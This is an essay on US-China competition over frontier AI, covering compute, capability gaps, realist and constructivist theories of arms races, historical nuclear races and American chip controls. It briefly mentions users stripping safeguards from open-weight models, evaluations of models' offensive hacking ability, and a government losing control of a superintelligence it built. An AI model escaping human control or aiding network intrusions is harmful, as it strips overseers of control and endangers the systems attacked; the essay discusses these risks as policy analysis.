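# Diplomacy, verification and cooperation in great-power competition over AI

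## The rivals, the technology and the two questions in dispute

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other as its main competitor. They compete mainly over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions, help with scientific research and increasingly work through long tasks on their own. The strongest American companies developing them are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; the Chinese ones include Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and China is backing a domestic chip industry to replace them. Summits between the two countries' leaders in 2026 have kept AI on the diplomatic agenda. People who study the rivalry disagree about why the two countries compete so hard and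 whether an agreement could slow them down.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the specialised chips that do it fastest come mainly from the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022, and that a single foundry in Taiwan makes almost all the chips that provide it.

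The field calls this computing power "compute". Analysts often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. They measure the work that goes into one model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

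To train a model, the developer links many thousands of chips in a data centre so that they work on one job. The model starts as a list of billions of random numbers, called weights. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this over trillions of words. In later stages, the model practises on tasks with a checkable result, such as repairing a piece of software, and the program strengthens whatever led to success. TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), a commentary by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng, suggests that this practice may take a growing share of compute, because a model meant to work unaided has to attempt each task many times.

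Whoever copies the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training, and that makes them worth stealing.

Running a model is called inference. Training occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, while inference consists of many smaller jobs, one for each request, and continues for as long as people use the model. Inference can also run on weaker chips spread across different locations. Developers also use a lot of compute for experiments, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides their compute use into research, training and inference.

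Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and modify these "open-weight" models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can strip the safeguards from a published model and that the developer cannot recall it.

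### Why governments want a lead

Officials and analysts give several reasons for wanting to be ahead in AI, and not all of them call for the same kind of lead. For economic growth, having the best model may matter less than how widely a country uses good ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that Chinese policy aims to get AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. American companies, Chan says, focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any mental task a human can. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who joined the same discussion, also argues that power comes from the wide use of AI and warns against mistaking test scores for that power.

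A lead of a few months can matter a great deal in cyber operations, because whoever first has a model that finds software flaws can use it to repair their own systems or break into someone else's. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes an April 2026 warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Chan is sceptical of much race talk, but he thinks it would be bad for the United States if China had a model on the level of Anthropic's Mythos, a strong hacking system with restricted access, and could try it on American defences first.

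Military planners hope AI will bring faster intelligence analysis, better-guided weapons and quicker decisions. Edelman worries about the speed. If an aircraft went down in an incident involving an air-defence system that uses some AI, and nobody could explain what happened, commanders would have less time than before to talk to the other side. The military stakes are therefore a reason to want both the technology and a working channel to the rival.

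AI may also speed up AI research. If a better model helps its makers build the next one sooner, a small lead could widen by itself, and a country that fell behind might never catch up. TMTPost reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because the company uses its own AI in research. METR could not rule out other causes. About six weeks before that estimate came out, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discussed what the laboratories themselves had published in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), and did not find it strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. The two positions are compatible, because research can go nearly twice as fast without continuing to accelerate indefinitely. Self-sustaining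 acceleration is what makes second place look intolerable, but it has the least evidence behind it.

Anthropic added a political reason in May 2026, arguing that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI. The company also sells frontier models and competes with the Chinese developers it wants held back.

### Where the two countries stood in December 2026

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

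*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which is shorter. It takes the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December and identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model and the highest-ranked Chinese model of any kind, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States by about three months among open-weight models.

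This figure rises each day until the next strong release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. The figure also leaves out anything the American laboratories have built but not released. Still, it is close to the four-month average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in the first months of 2026.

Percentages are much less useful, because they depend on how the testers built the scale. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, and Stanford HAI had judged in the spring that the distance between the top models had "closed almost completely". But on the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro stands 8 percent below Claude Fable 5.2. On another index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis,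 Kimi scores 47 and Claude 65, a gap of 28 percent, and TMTPost notes that no Chinese model appears in the top ten. Kimi had ranked fourth on that index before the company added harder software and science tasks in late October.

The gap also varies widely by skill, as the reception of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at front-end coding, which means building what a user sees on a web page. That April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. Raschka's method puts K3 95 days behind at its launch. K3 was far behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI, reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a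 company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 also never gained full control of the target when tested on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

AISI found in December that the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed comparably to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks. The institute had estimated in July that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, and it thinks that gap has broadly held.

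The gap in compute is far larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute that has come into use since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, runs an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei used smuggling to get ten times its whole domestic supply of memory in 2028, Epoch AI calculates that it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output, because the performance of its AI chips would by then also limit it.

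China can be only three months behind with a seventh of the compute partly because a single training run needs only a small share of a country's chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this point about export controls, which constrain a whole industry more easily than they stop one model. Efficiency explains more of how China keeps up. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about a fifth of the training compute of GPT-4, a model 22 months older, and scored well above it. Chinese developers also learn from American models by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, though *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who say this is not the only explanation. A shortage of compute should first limit how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve. By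 Epoch AI's count, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together make from AI.

### What people mean by an "AI race"

US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In a podcast, Brookings played that clip to two Washington analysts, Chan and Edelman, and asked whether "race" was the right word. Chan said no, because it oversimplifies. Edelman thought both governments use the word to advance other aims, and that in the United States it often justifies a policy after the fact, while in China it is more built into politics. Their impressions do not settle what either government intends, but the analysts are right that "AI arms race" covers several activities that can happen separately.

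In commercial competition, companies fight over customers and revenue, while in an arms race, states build up military capability in response to each other. Racing, in the sense that matters most for safety, means developing AI faster and less safely than one otherwise would, for fear that a rival will get ahead.

American companies' use of cheap Chinese models is an example of commercial competition without racing. Edelman reports that US companies privately say they are uneasy about running Chinese open-weight models but run them anyway, because they cost 5 percent as much as American ones and the work does not require anything better. The Chinese developer wins these customers on price, without having to skip a safety test or bring a release forward, and the American firm that loses the sale can respond with a cheaper model of its own. An arms race can also proceed without racing in this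 sense, if each military tests its AI systems thoroughly before fielding them. Racing can also occur within one country. The American laboratories are competing to reach AGI first, and any of them that cuts its testing short for fear of the others is racing, regardless of what China does.

The distinction matters for policy because an agreement to limit racing could avoid restricting the sale of cheap models, and it might not have to restrict most military uses either.

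### The two questions

Analysts disagree about whether the position of the two states compels them to race or their leaders choose to. Some point to structural pressure, an incentive that comes from a state's position among other states, whoever governs it. They argue that, with no authority above the two states to protect the one that falls behind, any government in Washington or Beijing would do much the same. Others see contingent choices, decisions that the same state in the same position could plausibly have made differently, based on particular beliefs about what AI will do and what the rival wants. If they are right, a change in leaders' beliefs could do much to ease the race, but if the pressure is structural, the incentives themselves have to change.

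The other, practical dispute is over whether an agreement could reduce racing between governments that do not trust each other. Neither would hold back on the other's word, so each would need verification, meaning evidence on whether the other side is keeping the agreement and a way to judge that evidence. Frontier training needs large clusters of scarce chips, which makes verification easier. However, weights are easy to copy, and better methods keep lowering the compute that a given result requires, so verification is still difficult.

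How much either side risks by slowing down depends on the gap between American and Chinese AI capability. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it is better to ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. A three-month pause could erase a three-month lead to the extent that Chinese progress is home-grown, but a slower American frontier would also slow China to the extent that its progress derives from American models.

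## The argument that international structure forces a race

Structural realism is a theory of international politics that explains what states do by their position among other states. A textbook guide from Oxford University Press contrasts it with classical realism, an older school that traced conflict to a will to power in human nature. Structural realists think that states would compete whatever their people were like, because no central authority protects them. Applied to AI, the theory leads to an argument with five premises:

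1. No authority stands above the United States and China that could make either of them keep a promise.
2. Neither state can be sure what the other intends, now or later.
3. A lead in AI could bring a large and lasting advantage.
4. Neither state can tell the other's civil AI from its military AI.
5. Neither state can check whether the other is holding back.

People who accept all five premises conclude that each state will race, whatever its government prefers. The two premises about authority and intentions come from general theory and apply to any pair of great powers. The other three are about AI and could be true this year but false in ten years.

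### Anarchy and uncertain intentions

Realists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a higher authority, not chaos. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who gave structural realism its modern form, reasoned from two assumptions, that states live under anarchy and that they want above all to survive. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago sets out Waltz's reasoning in *Reckless States and Realism*. A state that has to protect itself will care about the balance of power and try to be somewhat stronger than its likely rivals.

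Mearsheimer thinks competition starts because some other state might have aggressive aims, or might acquire them one day, and that Waltz left this out. In an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), he points out that if every state wanted only to survive, none would have a reason to attack and so none would have a reason to be afraid. But no leader can know another state's future intentions, and a state under attack has nobody to call for help, which he named the "911 problem" after the American emergency number. He also assumes that states act rationally and have some means of attacking each other. From these premises he concludes that they have no choice but to compete for power.

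According to *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's main book in The National Interest, structural realists are split over whether states settle for enough power or keep seeking more. In AI, a government that wants to be somewhat ahead could be content with a lead of a few months and might use part of it for safety work, but one that wants all the power it can get has no obvious point at which to stop. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), reviews scholars who apply to technology the view that states keep seeking power. Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim, for example, argued in 2018 that a rising state has to innovate to keep growing, and that the dominant state will respond by cutting off the rising state's supply of technology.

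The premise that no authority stands above states is hard to dispute. Waltz accepts in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed, but this condition still holds, since no court or world government can order Washington or Beijing to slow down. Charles Glaser, another structural realist, observes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that anarchy does not vary, while the attractiveness of cooperating does. Anarchy alone therefore cannot explain why rivals compete at some times and cooperate at others. It can even favour cooperation. If a build-up would frighten a rival into a bigger one, restraint may be in the interest of a state that has only itself to rely on. Mearsheimer himself points out that Moscow and Washington made arms control agreements during the Cold War.

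The premise about intentions is more open to challenge. Mearsheimer says that anyone who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow". His interviewer suggested that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had done so in the 1980s by cutting the forces that would have allowed a surprise attack on the West. Mearsheimer replied that the Soviet Union was falling apart, so the West was responding to its weakness and had learned little about its aims. He conceded that a state could in theory prove its peaceful intentions by building only defensive weapons, but objected that these are hard to tell from offensive ones in practice. If so, how uncertain states must be about each other's intentions depends partly on the technology they are building.

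Uncertainty about a rival's intentions also does not determine how a state should respond. In the same interview, Mearsheimer says he would rather have lived with a nuclear-armed Iraq than fought the 2003 war. He could not know what Iraq would want in fifteen years, but he weighed the options and thought containment was better. By the same reasoning, a government that cannot rule out Chinese or American aggression still has to compare the consequences of racing and waiting.

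### The security dilemma and Jervis's four worlds

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why anarchy produces fierce competition at some times and much less at others. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. One of his examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel, even if Britain had no intention of doing so. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British government objected that it could only be a weapon for use against Britain.

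The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to hold one's own. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival can answer with a smaller one still, and the arms race dies out. In a crisis, if striking first gives an advantage, two states that would both prefer peace may each attack for fear that the other is about to.

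The other variable is whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its aggressive intent. Fortifications are the clearest example of a defensive weapon because they cannot move into enemy territory. Most weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, whom Jervis quotes, thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive always depended on "which end of it you are looking at".

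Together, the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Even satisfied states arm like aggressors, and arms races are likely. | The dilemma exists, but both sides may be able to feel secure at once. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Satisfied states can arm differently from aggressors, whose weapons give warning. | Doubly stable. Satisfied states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

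Jervis thinks most of history most resembles the world where offensive and defensive weapons look alike but defence has the advantage. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, though mainly because of what its leaders believed. They had seen Prussia win quick victories under Bismarck and expected attack to succeed again, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis argues that they would have been living in the doubly stable world if they had understood the weapons they already owned.

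### Where AI belongs among the four worlds

Much of AI fits the row in which attack and defence look alike. A model that finds software flaws can serve either purpose, and inspecting its chips or weights would not show which one its owner intends. AI policies are just as hard to classify. Kot asks whether American chip restrictions are defensive, because they keep critical technology from a rival, or offensive, because they hold back the rival's industry. Scholars disagree on what the two words mean outside military affairs.

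*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) surveys the disagreement over whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Some analysts expect it to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would struggle to overcome them. There is little evidence to settle the argument because the systems in question do not exist yet.

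A use of AI that sounds purely protective could still be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues mention the worry that AI might make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Nuclear deterrence works because each side's cities are exposed to the other's missiles. A state that could shield its own population could threaten its rival without fearing retaliation, which is why Jervis counts such shields as offensive.

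Putting all of AI in one cell of the table would probably be a mistake. Jervis classes systems that warn of an attack as purely defensive, so AI used only for such warning would belong in the bottom row, while AI for breaking into networks would not. But the same general-purpose model might do both, which moves the technology as a whole back towards the top. Whether it belongs on the left or the right is unknown, and governments will act on what they believe about it, as they did in 1914.

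### How long a lead lasts and how it becomes power

A lead in AI gives a state lasting power only if the lead survives long enough for the state to turn it into something else. Recent leads have been short, and China is only three months behind with a seventh of the compute, which suggests that catching up takes less compute than leading. Rendall and colleagues also cite writers who expect espionage to wipe out any advantage soon after it appears.

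Some kinds of power take much longer to build than others. A few months may be enough in cyber operations. Economic strength grows more slowly because it depends on how widely a country uses AI, and Kot draws on research that finds the same for general-purpose technologies. Military strength is also slow to build because new designs must go through procurement and production. If that takes years, a three-month lead in models will disappear long before it strengthens an army.

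This assumes that technology keeps advancing at roughly its present pace. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half of those asked thought there was at least an even chance that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. At ten times the speed, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. A state that trailed its rival by the same number of months as today could then be far behind in weapons. Sceptics reply that factories, field tests and armies would not speed up nearly as much as research.

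The argument also holds only if the state that wins the race gains the advantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that a government could build superintelligence first and then lose control of it. Neither country would then benefit from the lead.

Even an uncertain advantage can cause a race, because fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. Jervis illustrates this with the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country had enough of a safety margin to survive if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Both camps faced the same rival under the same anarchy but disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. The case for an AI race depends on a similar judgement, with a wider range of possible answers, from a temporary loss of customers to permanent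 subordination.

### Telling civil AI from military AI

Civil AI is hard to tell from military AI partly because a general-purpose model can easily switch from one use to the other. Kot argues that the technology cannot be the whole explanation, because Americans also judge the country that holds it. Taiwan dominates advanced chipmaking, yet the United States worries much less about Taiwan than about China's technological rise.

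Kot argues that foreign governments tend to treat a country's civil technology as if it were military when they see two features in its political economy. The first is strong state control over private companies. If officials can appoint a firm's directors, supply its credit or threaten it with punishment, they can also get it to pass technology to the army. The second is close civil-military integration, meaning that the civil and defence industries share many of their technologies, staff and factories. A civil advance is then likely to be put to military use. Under these conditions, a peaceful government has trouble reassuring others, and an aggressive government can easily hide its intentions.

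Kot tests the idea on American export controls. From the 1990s, Washington's policy allowed sales of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, to civil buyers in China, but barred sales that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. This worked only as long as officials could tell civil buyers from military ones. Blacklisted firms could also set up new firms under other names and keep importing until the authorities caught up. As Xi Jinping's government drew companies and the army closer together, American officials lost confidence in the distinction between civil and military buyers, and in October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China.

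The history fits the theory, but it is a single case, as Kot acknowledges. A general rise in American fear of China could have produced both the tighter controls and the suspicion of Chinese firms. The contrast between Chinese state capitalism and American free enterprise is also too simple. Kot cites research finding that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defence innovation more deeply than China does. American AI companies that once turned down military work have increasingly accepted it, so officials in Beijing have good reason to wonder whether an American model is meant for civilian or military use.

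A purely structural argument cannot fully explain why the two states find each other's civil and military AI hard to tell apart, because part of the reason is how each government has chosen to organise its economy. Another government in the same international position could have kept its companies further from its army. A state could also start making its civil AI easier to tell from its military AI, although its rival would want evidence that the separation was real.

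### Checking restraint

Whether one state can check another's restraint is an empirical question. Rendall and colleagues divide it into whether inspectors could verify a limit on AI and whether governments would tolerate the monitoring this required. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors could then no longer rely on finding large clusters of scarce chips.

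The more a state would lose if its rival cheated, the better verification has to be. Jervis notes that states that can tolerate being deceived have time to wait and see, and so find it easier to trust others. Suppose a secret project needed two years to produce a decisive lead. Inspectors who took six months to find it would still leave time for a response. If the project needed only three months, the same inspectors would find it after the rival already had its lead.

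### What follows if only some premises hold

The five premises give each state a reason to fear coming second, but they do not show that racing would make it safer. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing creates its own dangers, including losing control of the AI and provoking a rival to attack before it falls too far behind. A government that thought these dangers worse than coming second would hold back even if it could not trust or inspect its rivals. The argument therefore also needs the premise that falling behind is worse than the risks of racing, and structural realism gives no reason to believe that about AI in particular.

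The two governments' behaviour also fits the conclusion badly. If international structure forced both states to race whatever they preferred, both should be racing now, but Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that they are. In public, at least, China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is only moderate evidence against the claim that governments have no choice, because a secret Chinese programme would not show up in public behaviour.

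If only some of the premises hold, the argument supports a weaker conclusion. If the only premises that hold are anarchy and uncertain intentions, states will stay wary and look after their own defence, but they can also sign treaties. If a lead in AI fades quickly and brings little advantage, a state can let its rival pull ahead for a while and respond later, even without inspections. If a lead matters but officials can tell civil AI from military AI, the two sides could limit military AI without restricting the rest of the economy, provided they could verify the limit.

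The most important case for diplomacy is one in which a lead in AI matters and civil and military AI look alike, but inspectors can check whether states are restraining themselves. The fear that would otherwise push states into a race then gives them a reason to accept limits. Jervis makes the general point that each side would give up its ability to exploit the other if the other were similarly restrained. International structure would then push both governments towards inspections.

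The pressure to race is strongest when a lead would last, the two kinds of AI are hard to tell apart, and no one can verify that a rival is holding back. Even then, its strength depends on how large and lasting a government expects the advantage to be, and two governments in the same position could reach different estimates.

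## The argument that the race comes from choices and beliefs

Many people who reject the structural argument accept that the United States and China operate under anarchy, but they think anarchy permits several outcomes, from an all-out race to close cooperation. In their view, the outcome depends on what leaders believe, on domestic politics and, in the case of AI, on the companies that build the technology.

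The best-known version of the thesis comes from the political scientist Alexander Wendt. Waltz had described the structure of international politics mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, points out that a state cannot tell from these two facts who its enemies are. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are much weaker neighbours of the United States, and Soviet missiles worried Washington in a way that British ones did not. These differences come from what the states have learned to expect of one another.

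Those expectations build up gradually. One state makes a move, such as massing troops or pulling them back. Another interprets the move and responds, and the first then has to interpret the response. After many rounds, each has a settled idea of the other as a friend, a rival or an enemy. Realists would say that a state whose survival is at stake should assume the worst from the beginning. Wendt replies that no society could function if people decided everything by the worst case, and that sensible actors go by probabilities, which depend on what the other side does. But he grants that a single aggressive state can force all the others to compete.

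Fiammenghi gives this argument less weight in *"Anarchy is what states make of it": true in a trivial sense*. If every state were peaceful and refused to compete, none would have to, but this is little help to a government that cannot tell whether its rival is peaceful.

Wendt gives two reasons why a race that began by choice may be hard to stop. Once states are competing, states that compete gain and states that trust others lose, so a government that changed course could end up worse off. Leaders have also made commitments to voters and allies that would be damaging to break. Someone can therefore believe that the AI race arose from avoidable decisions and still doubt that either government could now easily leave it.

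### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice run a crash programme against a rival that turned out not to be racing. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes both cases, drawing mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s.

In August 1939, the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge work on an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and several of the physicists behind the American effort were Jewish refugees who knew what to expect from Hitler. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941. It became known as the Manhattan Project and took 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year.

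In June 1942, Germany decided against a comparable effort and kept only a small research programme. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The work would also have taken raw materials and workers away from other weapons, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the programme, could not rule out that a chain reaction would set fire to the atmosphere. The United States continued its own project. In late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter, and resigned. No other scientist left the project for that reason, and three months after Germany surrendered, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Belfield thinks the mistaken fear of a German bomb may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, though nobody can know what the United States would have done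 without it.

Fears of a missile gap began after the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November, a panel of American experts warned of the gap in the Gaither Report. According to Ellsberg, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps even by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off and left the United States unable to retaliate. The United States hurried to build its own ICBMs.

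The missile gap was in America's favour. Ellsberg puts the Soviet force in 1961 at four ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones, though these figures come from his memoir and not from the intelligence files. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but Moscow had decided in 1958 against a large build-up. The US Army and Navy had doubted the high estimates of Soviet missiles, but others in government sidelined the two services. New intelligence showed in 1961 that the estimates were too high, but the United States did not slow its missile programme.

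Belfield chose these cases as warnings and does not claim that most races are mistaken. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one four years after the Second World War. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also accepts that some crash programmes are justified, and recommends collecting more intelligence on rivals and assessing it soberly.

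A structural realist can reply that the Americans were right to race given what they knew, since a state that cannot see its rival's plans has to prepare for bad ones. Belfield largely agrees about the decision to start the Manhattan Project. The reply is weaker for the countries that held back. Structure can explain some of Germany's restraint, because its shortage of materials was part of its position. But the Soviet Union faced the same anarchy as the United States, with at least as much to fear, and still chose to build far fewer missiles than Ellsberg believed it could have.

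### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

If a false belief in a race can start one, people who spread that belief bear some responsibility for the result. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) argue in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race, like a race itself, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. In the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argues that the story of a race to decisive advantage is false but could be self-fulfilling. Officials who think a rival is racing will fund a competing effort, which gives the rival a reason to start racing.

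Companies have invoked a race with China to seek public money and oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up with a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed a Californian bill on safety testing and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan.

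Talk of a race may also weaken advocates of caution in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out in 2025. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

That is a single remark, and the lobbying record shows only that companies used the story and stood to gain from it, not that Washington would have behaved differently without it. Transformer's article is also based on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two are not independent. A structural realist would add that the story persuades people because China really is a strong rival, and that the same lobbyists could not have alarmed Congress about a country like Canada.

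In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, avoids this dispute by granting for the sake of argument that there is a race. The case for scrapping safety rules to win it still depends on three assumptions: that a lead won this way would last, that the rules slow developers down a great deal, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would. Abiri rejects all three. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Such percentages depend on the test, but the three-month lag of December 2026 supports the same point. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that racing ahead often speeds up rivals because they copy the leader.

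If Abiri is right, international structure could force two states to compete without forcing them into a race in which they give up safety for speed. Governments that cut safety rules would then be making a poor choice that the structure did not require.

### What China is aiming for

Arguments that the United States should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually assume that China is racing too. Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects that assumption in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, and Chinese policy documents give this view considerable support. According to Transformer, China's fullest national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths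 for general artificial intelligence".

The Chinese government's actions suggest the same. A state project to reach AGI by American methods would require central control of the country's compute, and the government has made no concerted attempt to establish it. Its top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach of training ever larger language models, and think that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

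The record may also mean that China would race if it could. In 2017, its State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to reach AGI. China may be concentrating on deployment because it lacks the resources to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. If that is the main reason, China could start racing once its laboratories have more of both.

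There is good evidence that Beijing's public policy in 2026 is to deploy AI widely, but much weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if it had as many chips as the United States. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that American advocates of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did. China's known plans do not support that claim, although it could still be true if China has a secret programme.

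### American chip controls since 2022

American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times in four years, while the two countries' positions have changed much less. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critic's history of the controls, lists later rules that changed the performance thresholds above which a chip needed a licence and blacklisted many more Chinese firms. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits.

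The Trump administration first tightened the controls by banning the H20 in April 2025. A month later, it withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, which would have controlled where advanced chips could go. Later it licensed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week, the Commerce Department placed new limits on China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

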